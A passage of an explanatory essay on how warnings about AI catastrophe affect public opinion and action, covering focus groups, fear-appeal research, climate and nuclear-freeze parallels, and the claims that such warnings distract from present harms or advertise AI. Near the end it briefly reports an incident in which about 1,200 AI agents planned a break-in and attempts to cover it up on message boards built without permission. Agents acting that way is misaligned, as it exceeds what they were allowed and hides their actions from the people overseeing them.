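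The improvement cannot be credited to the Hugging Face story alone, because Engagious changed several things at once. The August script also contained the admission about science fiction and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with an argument that it is dehumanising. Two or three weeks of news had also passed. Engagious does not report how many people took part, what the dial scores were or who paid for the research. Focus groups are normally small, and their members are not a random sample of the public. Members also hear one another, so one horrified person can affect everybody else. The result is promising enough to test in an experiment that would randomly assign several hundred conservatives to hear either the executives' warnings or the incident, with the rest of the script unchanged.

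Campaigners are already using the incident. 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a page that helps Americans contact Congress, describes it in one sentence, then mentions a second incident and the concerns of AI companies' employees.

### People who wanted regulation without fearing catastrophe

In the July groups, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. They wanted the Department of Energy to test AI systems for dangers and companies to report worrying incidents. They also wanted a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis, tighter export controls on AI chips, state safety laws if Congress did nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

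Conservatives accepted these policies grudgingly, and liked specific measures better than "more regulation". Some conservative men feared China would not restrain itself if America did, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals doubted the government could enforce the rules, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Participants had just heard a script in favour of safety measures, so their support was probably higher than it would be in an ordinary conversation. Engagious also tested an optimistic script, which did badly, but its promises of miraculous progress in health and food may not have been the best case the industry could make.

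This support helps the strategy proposed by Trippenbach and colleagues, who hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to measures such as independent audits and safety tests before release, which would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. They admit that a campaign about children might instead end with age limits on chatbots. Engagious' participants were willing to go further than age limits without first accepting that AI might kill everyone. But the groups did not show whether people who fear catastrophe would work harder for these policies.

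### Do the two studies conflict?

Trippenbach and colleagues asked which of several short messages people found most compelling. Engagious asked whether people came to see catastrophe as plausible after a longer script that had already discussed jobs and children. Both results can be true. People may find a sentence about extinction less compelling than one about jobs when they see the two side by side, but still be persuaded by it after hearing about nearer problems and a real incident. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, made a similar point in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, saying that people's focus on present problems "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films.

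The two studies disagree about how firmly to rule out talk of catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues expect that a popular movement built around it would be hard to create and might be counterproductive. They reached that view nine months before the Hugging Face incident, when campaigners had fewer real events to describe. Engagious' results suggest that part of the problem was a lack of examples, which campaigners now have.

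Researchers could help settle this by repeating the message test with the original 18 messages and three new ones that connect extinction to the Hugging Face incident. If the new messages score closer to those about jobs and children, then abstraction was a large part of the problem with the earlier extinction warnings. If they also score near the bottom, people probably resist the subject itself, and a better example will not be enough.

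## Can warnings of doom make people less likely to act?

A warning can leave people more alarmed and less active if it persuades them that the danger is grave and that nothing they do will matter. Critics of disempowering rhetoric think much existential-risk language has this effect. Experiments on health and climate messages partly support them. Frightening messages tend to work better when they include a remedy, but on average even those without one do more good than harm. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that would settle whether warnings about AI make people less likely to act.

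The disempowerment argument has four steps:

1. People act against a threat when they believe that it is serious and that acting would help.
2. Warnings of doom make the threat seem more serious.
3. Some warnings of doom also make acting seem less useful.
4. If acting comes to seem useless enough, people will do less than before, however alarmed they are.

Most of the disagreement is about how often the last step happens, which surveys of concern cannot reveal.

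Warnings can make action seem useless in different ways. Some offer no remedy, as with Mrinank Sharma's "the world is in peril". Some make the outcome sound settled, as when a columnist says we have reached the point of no return. Others leave the remedy to insiders, as when Jacob Coxon addressed his one direct request to researchers in AI laboratories. Each problem needs a different response. Sharma's readers needed to hear of something that would help, while people who think it is too late need a reason to believe it isn't. Someone who already thinks a treaty would work may only want to know how an ordinary citizen could help achieve one.

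Critics who say that hopeless warnings make people less likely to act may mean that people do less than if they had heard nothing, or only that they do less than if they had heard a better warning. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

### From fear to action or avoidance

In 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte set out the most influential account of how warnings can discourage action, the extended parallel process model. Suppose a woman reads that AI could kill everyone within ten years. She first judges how bad the threat would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect her (susceptibility). If she thinks it trivial or far-fetched, she stops paying attention and takes no interest in any remedy.

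If the threat frightens someone, she then judges efficacy, meaning whether the proposed remedy would work and whether she could carry it out. If she believes both, she tries to reduce the danger, perhaps by reading about a bill or phoning her representative. Witte called this response danger control.

When either answer is no, she is still frightened but can reduce only her fear, not the threat. Witte called this fear control. Examples include avoiding the subject, rejecting the message and playing down the threat, according to *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026). People can also reason their way out of fear. A driver who sees a frightening film about texting at the wheel but doubts that he can stop may convince himself that he texts safely, according to *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while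 driving*. Someone warned about AI might similarly decide that the danger is science fiction. This looks like the avoidance of thoughts of death that Trippenbach and colleagues described, but in Witte's model the cause is the lack of a usable remedy, so supplying one should help.

The idea that fear can fail to persuade people is older than the model. In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school students lectures on tooth decay, and the most frightening lecture changed their reported habits least. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the reactions they identified: inattention, aggression towards the speaker, and defensive avoidance, such as forgetting the message or denying that the threat matters.

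Witte added the idea that the effect of fear depends on efficacy. More threat should produce more action among people who feel capable and less among people who feel helpless. The same extinction warning might therefore prompt a congressional aide to act and discourage a retired teacher from acting. However, Witte did not specify how much threat is too much for a given amount of efficacy, so researchers can fit the model to almost any result afterwards.

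The model also comes from health research, where a person who gets a vaccine protects herself whatever her neighbours do, whereas nobody can regulate AI alone. For a campaign against a shared danger to work, people must believe that enough others will act too, so collective efficacy matters at least as much as confidence in one's own abilities.

### What a phone call is worth

Political scientists reached a similar conclusion by asking why anyone votes. In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, building on work by Anthony Downs, proposed that a person takes part when

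pB − C + D > 0.

Here p is the probability that her action changes the outcome, and B is how much better the good outcome would be than the bad one. C is what she gives up by acting, and D is what she gains from taking part whatever the result, such as the satisfaction of doing her duty.

The following invented example is about phoning a representative to ask for a law on AI, with everything except p measured in arbitrary points:

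| What the person has heard | p | B | C | D | pB − C + D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.005 | 1,000 | 10 | 3 | −2 |
| "The world is in peril" | 0.005 | 3,000 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| "We are past the point of no return" | 0 | 3,000 | 10 | 3 | −7 |

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to make a phone call about AI risk, and at first it is not quite worth making. Learning that the world is in peril triples B, the benefit if the call helps, because there is more to lose, so she picks up the phone. Then she hears that the point of no return has passed. Now p, the chance that her call will help, is zero however large B is, so she has less reason to call than before she heard anything.

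A merely discouraging warning need not have this effect. With B at 3,000, the call remains worthwhile as long as p is above 7/3,000, or about 0.0023. She would still call if her confidence fell by half. Roniger found that readers of her hopeful article were more inclined to think regulation would be effective, which suggests that wording can also raise p.

Real values of p are far smaller than those in the table. The chance that one vote decides a national election is often less than one in a million, so a purely self-interested person would stay at home. This is why Riker and Ordeshook included D, and D weakens the disempowerment argument. If the woman in the example had a stronger sense of duty, with D at 12 instead of 3, she would phone even with p at zero, since 0 − 10 + 12 is positive. Some people protest because they could not live with having done nothing, and a warning about the end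 of humanity might well strengthen that feeling.

Fear may also make it harder to act. If thinking about AI is distressing, then reading a bill or attending a meeting about it is upsetting as well as time-consuming.

### Do frightening messages backfire?

Health authorities have disagreed for decades about whether frightening messages work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. The largest attempt to settle the question was a meta-analysis by Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), *Appealing to Fear*, which pooled the results of experiments covering 248 samples and 27,372 participants. It compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and examined whether their attitudes,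 intentions or behaviour moved in the recommended direction.

On average, the frightening messages worked, with an effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Tannenbaum and colleagues then tested two hypotheses about efficacy that match the two meanings of the disempowerment argument. The strong hypothesis is that a fear appeal backfires if it lacks a statement about efficacy, and the weak one is that it still works, but less well.

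The results supported the weak hypothesis. Messages with an efficacy statement had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those without one. The lower figure was still clearly above zero, and the researchers identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. In the 21 samples that allowed a comparison, however, highly frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones. If that holds for AI, campaigners may gain little by saying "everyone dies" instead of "a grave danger".

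Two other results are relevant to political campaigns. Fear appeals had twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended a repeated one (0.21), so fear may be better at prompting a phone call than years of volunteering. Messages that stressed only how severe a threat was improved attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour could have been zero. Messages that also stressed the audience's personal risk changed behaviour too. People who hear that AI may kill everyone do not necessarily picture it happening to them.

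These averages combine experiments with very different results. In Norman Wong and Joseph Cappella's study of anti-smoking messages, the threat had no effect on 277 people who received little information about efficacy and an effect of 0.81 on 278 who received a lot, as Witte would have predicted. But in a smaller study of exercise, the threat worked best without any efficacy message, so each side can cite an experiment in its favor.

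In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated messages that did not mention efficacy from those that cast doubt on it, and counted only intentions and behaviour as outcomes. Their 158 comparisons covered 19,736 people.

| Information in the message | Comparisons | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| The remedy works | 81 | 0.35 |
| Nothing on whether the remedy works | 60 | 0.18 |
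| The remedy may not work | 17 | 0.23 |
| The audience can carry it out | 44 | 0.29 |
| Nothing on whether the audience can carry it out | 104 | 0.31 |
| The remedy is hard to carry out | 10 | 0.09 |

Assuring people that the remedy works made a clear difference, but assuring them that they could carry it out did not, perhaps because most adults already know how to make an appointment or brush their teeth. Messages that cast doubt on the remedy still had a positive effect. Messages that called the remedy difficult had the lowest estimated effect, which was compatible with no effect, but the estimate came from only 575 people and the difference could be due to chance. This is at most a hint that leaving the remedy to insiders is a mistake.

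However, these studies cannot rule out that fatalistic warnings make people less likely to act. Researchers define a fear appeal as a message about what will happen to people who do not follow a recommendation, so every such message implies that something can help. Even the discouraging ones were fairly mild. In one, readers learned that they could catch HIV even while using a condom, which is much less discouraging than learning that they will die whatever they do. Hardly anyone has tested messages that contain no recommendation, such as "We are past the point of no return."

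In their 2013 meta-analysis, *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok were much less optimistic about appeals to fear. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured what people did, and only six qualified. In those, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six studies are a small basis for a general rule, but they were better designed to answer the question than most studies in the larger meta-analyses. Tannenbaum and colleagues, for example, compared messages with and without efficacy statements mostly across different experiments on different topics, and many of those experiments measured only attitudes or intentions.

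The gap between what people intend and what they do is a problem throughout this research. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviews 54 articles and concludes that fear affects attitudes more than intentions or behaviour. Only one study measured behaviour, and it found that a frightening flipchart made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled driving experiments and found a strong correlation (0.64) between threatening messages and fear, but earlier research on whether such messages improve driving had been inconsistent.

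An experiment during the pandemic illustrates how hard it is to test Witte's model properly. In *Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?*, a more threatening article slightly raised perceived threat but not intentions to follow health advice. The researchers also tried and failed to vary how effective people thought the measures were. Participants had been hearing about the virus for months, so one more article was unlikely to change their minds. The same may be true of Americans who have followed the AI news of 2026.

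### Gloom and the climate

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than smoking or tooth decay, because no individual can solve it. Fear appeals about climate change also seem to be weak. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06 for environmental topics, though Tannenbaum and colleagues, who used a broader set of outcomes, found 0.24 for environmental and social topics.

*"Fear Won't Do It"* (2009), by Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole, is the classic statement of the case against using fear to communicate climate change. In their British studies, people discussed and sorted images of climate change. Dramatic pictures of its effects attracted attention and made the problem seem important, but they also tended to leave people feeling unable to do anything, which is consistent with the disempowerment argument. Pictures of practical measures, such as saving energy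 at home, made people feel more capable but made the problem seem less important. However, the samples were small, and the researchers recorded how people felt, not what they did afterwards.

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a literary passage. One message described the consequences of climate change in a "doom and gloom" style. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for policies such as carbon taxes, and said whether they would share a fact about diet and emissions on social media. Finally, they could complete up to eight pages of a tedious task, searching for certain combinations of digits. The researchers paid for a tree to be planted for each page a participant finished.

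The gloomy message raised willingness to share, an easy public act, by 12.1 per cent, more than anything else the researchers tried. It worked even on people who generally did not believe in climate change. But it reduced the number of trees people earned, which took laborious private effort, and it lowered support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change.

This would help explain why alarming posts about AI spread so widely while so few people volunteer. The researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action* that individual action might seem futile when the stakes are so high. They thought the result vindicated both David Wallace-Wells, whose book *The Uninhabitable Earth* described a terrifying future, and the climate scientist Michael Mann, who had warned that "doomerism" would demoralise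 people.

The evidence that people felt helpless is weaker than this suggests. Three other interventions also reduced tree planting, including an appeal to work together and an exercise in which people wrote to a child of the future about what they were doing for the climate, neither of which sounds disempowering. All four interventions took a long time to complete, so participants may have had less patience left for the digit task. Some of the negative effects remained when the researchers adjusted for time, but they list learned helplessness as only one possible explanation. Tree planting is also not much like political action, and someone who thinks planting a few trees is futile might reasonably put more effort into demanding a carbon tax.

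In a linked experiment, academics tried to predict the American results. On tree planting, they did no better than simple rules such as assuming that nothing would have any effect. Confident predictions that gloomy messages will discourage people from acting, or spur them to act, therefore deserve some suspicion, even from behavioural scientists.

Surveys show that climate fatalism is common. In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56 per cent agreed that "humanity is doomed". The survey did not establish whether they had given up. Jennifer Marlon and colleagues found in 2019 that Americans who doubted humanity would do enough about climate change were more likely to support climate policy and take political action. Those who doubted that humans could affect the climate at all were less likely to do so. Pessimism about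 what people will do is therefore apparently compatible with activism. These are correlations, though, and people who do nothing may adopt fatalism as an excuse.

Warnings may also fail by provoking what psychologists call reactance. People who feel pressured may resist to assert their freedom to decide. Yanni Ma, Graham Dixon and Jay Hmielowski reported in 2019 that even basic facts about the scientific consensus on climate change provoked reactance in some sceptical readers. Sander van der Linden and colleagues replied that their own large experiment had found no such effect.

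The distinction between helplessness and reactance matters because telling readers exactly what to do helps those who feel helpless, but suspicious readers may resent it, which could make their reactance worse. The fall in policy support that Vlasceanu and colleagues found among doubters looks more like reactance than despair, since people who scarcely believe in climate change have little reason to despair about it.

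Giving people a task is not enough either. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, a more recent comparison of many strategies, found that telling people their carbon footprints did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote doing so. A personal chore may seem too small, compared with a global danger, to make people feel effective.

### When dread and mass action went together

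The campaign for a nuclear freeze is the strongest counterexample to the idea that talk of extinction stops people from acting. In 1980 the American arms control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Two years later, amid intense fear of nuclear war, about a million people demonstrated in New York. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed the freeze, and in 1983 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of it.

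Antinuclear campaigners described the threat bluntly. Doctors toured the country describing what one bomb would do to the city where they were speaking. Jonathan Schell's bestseller *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) argued that nuclear war could extinguish humanity. Many people who heard these warnings evidently still believed that action could help.

*The Day After*, which about 100 million Americans watched on 20 November 1983, is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests. The film showed the destruction of towns in Kansas and Missouri and offered little hope. But the New York march had taken place seventeen months earlier, so the film did not create the movement, and polls soon after the broadcast found little change in opinion on nuclear policy. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary that the film had left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty eliminating a class of missiles,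 but he had many other reasons to sign it.

Scholars and campaigners have disagreed about why so many people acted. Some say fear moved them. Others say the freeze gave frightened people something to do, because an ordinary voter could understand the proposal in a sentence and support it at a town meeting or in a state referendum. On the second view, the campaign succeeded because it combined high threat with high efficacy, and so illustrates Witte's model. Schell, too, presented extinction as something people could still choose to prevent.

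The sociologist David Meyer put more weight on political circumstances in *A Winter of Discontent* (1990). Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war had alienated many experts and politicians, who then supported the nuclear freeze movement. If Meyer is right, a campaign with the same slogans might have failed a few years earlier.

Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1986, while the freeze movement was still active, that frightening talk energised people who were already activists but left most others numb. A million marchers were less than half a per cent of the American population. Fear could have mobilised them while discouraging many more people who stayed at home, and a history of the movement would naturally focus on the marchers. However, about seven in ten Americans told pollsters that they supported a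 freeze, so most people who stayed at home had not rejected the proposal.

Warnings of catastrophe also accompanied public action before the nuclear age and in recent climate campaigns. After the First World War, many people feared that the next war would destroy civilisation. Palladium's essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, though generally sceptical of such predictions, credits this fear with inspiring popular movements, the League of Nations and the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the construction of warships. It notes that writers of the period treated the end of civilisation as an open question. In 2019 the climate activist Greta Thunberg told leaders at Davos, "I want you to panic". That year, people who were alarmed could join the school strikes, as millions did, or Extinction Rebellion, which blocked roads in London.

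These movements show that warnings of extinction don't always suppress action. They leave open whether a warning that nothing can be done is harmful, because none of them relied on that message, which would make it hard to organise a march.

### Has anyone tested this on AI?

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to hear either that an AI catastrophe is preventable or that it is inevitable, and then recorded what they did. The closest are Roniger's experiment, which measured only intentions to act, and Social Change Lab's petition trial, which compared different harms rather than hopeful and hopeless wording.

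PauseAI's sign-ups jumped in the week of Coxon's warning, even though his thread gave ordinary readers nothing to do, which is some evidence against the strong form of the argument. But nobody counts the people who read the thread and decided there was no point in acting, so sign-ups alone don't show whether a more hopeful warning would have attracted more.

A direct test would need four groups. Two would read a severe warning about extinction, and two a milder warning about AI. Within each pair, one group would read that the public still has time to secure a law, and the other that the outcome is effectively settled. The researchers would ask everyone how worried they were and whether they thought action could make a difference, then offer them a real petition and a link for contacting a representative. A fifth group that read nothing about AI would show whether the hopeless version made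 people less likely to act than no warning at all, or only less likely than the hopeful version did.

If the disempowerment argument is right, people who read the severe and hopeless text would worry a lot, but few would sign. If 10 per cent signed after one text and 13 per cent after another, the researchers would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That sample would be larger than those in most studies of AI warnings so far, but much smaller than the one in the climate experiment. A follow-up could show how people react when a deadline passes. Someone who heard in 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" to act may conclude in 2028 that the warning was false or that it is too late to act.

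### Rewriting an alarming sentence

The invented warning "AI is going to kill us all, and we are past the point of no return" combines the worst features of the warnings discussed here. This version keeps the threat: "AI companies are racing to build machines that could kill us all, but Congress can still stop them until independent experts judge the machines safe. You can call your representative today to demand that law."

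The danger in the new sentence is just as severe, but the word "still" means that the outcome is open. The law is a remedy that could plausibly work, and readers can help to obtain it by phoning. One call will not pass a law, so a campaigner might add how many other people in the district have already phoned, which would strengthen collective efficacy as long as the number was true and not too small. A speaker who thinks that disaster is almost certain if the machines are built could replace "could" with "would" without making readers feel more helpless. But someone who believes that it is too late could not honestly use the sentence.

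*Hope in the Depths of Despair* gives a reason to keep describing the threat when offering a remedy. In its experiment, participants read about the danger of HPV, a virus that causes genital warts, and then about how well a vaccine works against it. Believing in the vaccine gave people more hope when they thought the threat was greater, and those who felt more hope were more willing to protect themselves. The effect may be weaker for AI, because calling Congress doesn't protect the caller the way a vaccine protects the person who receives it.

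## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms or advertise the technology?

An extinction warning could move people to act and still do harm if it distracted them from more urgent problems or left them impressed by the companies that make AI. Critics often make both complaints at once. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Baker also said that such talk distracts the public and regulators from AI's concrete harms, according to PopSci's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs*, an essay published after Jacob Coxon's resignation, also argues that awe at AI's power brings in funding and that speculation about what a future machine might decide draws attention away from what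 its makers are choosing to do now.

The complaints that extinction warnings distract from present harms and that they advertise the technology need separate evidence. A warning might make people forget about biased hiring software and also turn them against AI companies, or it might make the technology more appealing without reducing their other worries.

### The distraction hypothesis

According to the distraction hypothesis, talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. Specialists raised this concern before ChatGPT appeared, in interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. One interviewee, a humanities scholar, said that stories about superintelligence are easy to tell, but that this does not mean superintelligence is the greatest risk.

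In June 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Later that year Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued that putting hypothetical dangers first diverts money and legislators' time. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a British House of Lords committee called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

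Some AI executives also thought extinction warnings were a distraction. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not want speculative predictions to crowd out nearer problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, thought that endless debate about extinction was an absurd use of the public's attention. Their criticism is some evidence against the view that extinction warnings serve the whole industry, though competing companies may well want the public to worry about different things.

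Few of these critics explained how the distraction would happen. Blake Richards and three co-authors tried to in a 2023 essay, arguing that attention is finite and that people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so everyone ends up focusing on the same danger. This does not establish which subject loses attention. Someone who spends half an hour reading about extinction might otherwise have spent it on football, and alarm about one danger of a technology can make people more willing to hear about others.

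The hypothesis also depends on a judgement about the danger, because attention to extinction is not misplaced if extinction is a serious possibility. *Big bang, low bar*, as its title suggests, responds to the *Nature* editorial by arguing that a danger this large deserves discussion even if it is improbable. Some people who fear extinction make the opposite complaint, that talk about bias and misinformation crowds out talk about survival.

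### Headlines about catastrophe

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on individuals. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 different people recruited through the survey platform Prolific: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

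Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, on one topic per group: catastrophic risks, present harms or AI's benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

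The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed people's ratings. Because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, they adjusted their P values upwards to guard against false positives. Researchers usually treat a result with an adjusted value below 0.05 as unlikely to be due to chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
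| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe without making people less worried about present harms. Six of the seven estimates for present harms rose, although only the February rise was clearly more than chance.

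The exception is the fall of 0.42 in May, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It is the best experimental evidence for the distraction hypothesis and deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. But the June experiment, which was the stronger test, did not reproduce it. In June, 4,800 people each rated every statement, while in May 3,000 people each rated only one statement of each kind. The June result has a margin of error of about ±0.29 points, so it is hard to reconcile with a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

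In June, people in every group also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally. Jobs and misuse also came ahead of extinction in the polls and message tests. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

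The experiments only partly address the wider dispute. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the public has had years of warnings, and a small shift that fades in a day could build up under constant repetition. The main results also come from separate ratings of each danger, so participants did not have to choose between dangers, as an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget must. Buolamwini's complaint was about money and legislation, and surveys of the public cannot measure effects on either.

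### Did money and attention move?

When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising AI hype, publicly admitted that he had been wrong to think extinction warnings distract from present harms. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He pointed out that warnings might distract the coalitions that lobby for laws even if they did not distract individuals, but he thought this had not happened either. In his view, campaigners for AI safety and AI ethics had benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, although they were generally unwilling to work together.

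In late 2023, an AI governance researcher looked for signs that the year's extinction warnings had drawn attention or money away from people working on present harms. The researcher disclosed a leaning towards those who worry about extinction.

Grants offer the simplest measure. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford's yearly support for Baker's institute rose by about 65 per cent over the same period. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take many months to settle a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings, but the figures rule out an immediate collapse in funding.

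The researcher also found that prominent critics of present harms gained Twitter followers at least as quickly during and after the burst of extinction coverage as before it. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. The British government's summit at Bletchley Park is a counterexample, because three of its four round tables on risk covered topics related to existential risk.

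The results for Google searches were more mixed. The researcher estimated how searches on a topic changed when searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, controlling for general interest in AI. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 standard deviations. Searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches about AI ethics by 0.1, and both falls were larger than chance would easily explain. The researcher acknowledged copyright as a possible exception but did not address AI ethics. Even so, searches on both topics were well above their earlier level by the end of the period. The method assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which the researcher admitted was untrue.

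All of this evidence is from a year when interest in all AI topics was growing, so critics of present harms might have gained even more money and followers without the extinction warnings. The figures also end long before the much louder warnings of 2026.

### How a warning might sell AI

The claim that extinction warnings advertise AI starts from the inference that a product able to end the world must be powerful. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), who teaches communication at Boston College, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope to sell shares to the public, and that their enormous valuations require them to be selling something extraordinary. He jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely answer your emails. Coxon had insisted that his warning was no marketing stunt. Serazio answers that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising",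 whether or not the speaker means it to be.

He also observes that hundreds of billions of dollars flowed into AI after the 2023 pause letter. The letter evidently did not scare investors off, but that doesn't show it attracted them. ChatGPT had already been a success for several months, which was a more obvious reason to invest.

Richard Seymour made a related argument in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, which Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises. He calls extinction warnings "criti-hype", Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that inflates expectations of the thing it criticises. He argues that the warnings also let companies cite the danger as a reason to build more powerful models quickly, since a careless company would overtake a careful one that slowed down. Seymour also supports the distraction hypothesis, arguing that unfounded threats divert both opposition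 and regulation from low wages, wasteful data centres and fraud.

He denies that language models have aims of their own, and cites accounts of the Hugging Face attack as an example of inflated language. OpenAI had connected its models to tools and loosened their restrictions for a test, so he thinks they were doing what people had set them up to do. Other writers on the left find this view complacent. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* stresses that about 1,200 agents planned the break-in, and attempts to cover it up, on message boards they had built without permission. OpenAI had not set them up to do that, and a reader can find it alarming without believing that the software wanted anything. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer count "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits of criticism they consider dangerously inadequate when governments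 and employers are already using AI against people.

Philip Ball criticizes who gets to speak about AI, arguing that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond ordinary comprehension. Calling AI dangerous flatters these men, because the danger is supposed to come from their genius. If technical progress is also treated as inevitable, the public is left to choose between insiders who promise wonders and insiders who predict disaster. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* goes further and claims that most alarmed insiders want people to accept AI as inevitable, so that the discussion moves from whether to build it to how. That may be true of some company heads, but not of the campaigners who have asked for a prohibition.

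In June 2026 the computer scientist Cal Newport coined the term "doom trolling" for AI companies' habit of solemnly describing the harms their products may cause while acting helpless to prevent them. Anthropic had just published a report about AI systems that might improve themselves beyond human control. Newport's *Dear AI Companies* compares this habit to Ford announcing that its pickup trucks may soon burst into flames and that it can do nothing about this so long as less cautious carmakers exist. He argues that if the companies believe their warnings, they should stop work at once and try to stop everyone else, and that otherwise they are causing millions of people anxiety in order to enrich a few shareholders.

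Many people at these companies would reject both descriptions. They believe that the danger is real and that a rival would build the same technology with less care. Newport replies in PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that no accepted principle of product safety lets a company sell something harmful because another country might sell it too. That is a serious moral objection to building the technology, but not to warning people about it. A company that stopped issuing warnings and kept building would be no safer, and the public would know less. One reader of Newport's essay compared the AI companies to oil companies, which knew about the dangers of their product in the 1970s and went to great lengths to conceal them.

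### What the speakers intend and what listeners conclude

Many of the people who warn of extinction have nothing to sell, so it is hard to accuse them of advertising in bad faith, as critics sometimes do. Yoshua Bengio runs a non-profit, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, Coxon gave up a salary at one of the world's most valuable start-ups, and Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to make the product illegal.

This reply has some gaps. The Contrarian points out that think tanks such as Yudkowsky's have received many millions of dollars from Silicon Valley, and an organisation that depends on donations benefits when donors are worried. Defector adds that almost everyone in the industry who predicts doom keeps working there. Still, people can believe the warning and keep a well-paid job, and it would be odd for donors to promote superintelligence by funding a campaign to ban it.

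There is little testimony that the warnings are deliberate marketing. Sam Altman dismissed a rival's security warning as "fear-based marketing", though OpenAI soon afterwards released its own security tool and restricted access to it, according to Fast Company Middle East. Chongwei Chen, who heads a small software company, told Moneywise (*What’s ‘doom trolling’ and why are AI leaders leaning so heavily into*) that he had seen executives call their safety posts "investor catnip", but he did not name them.

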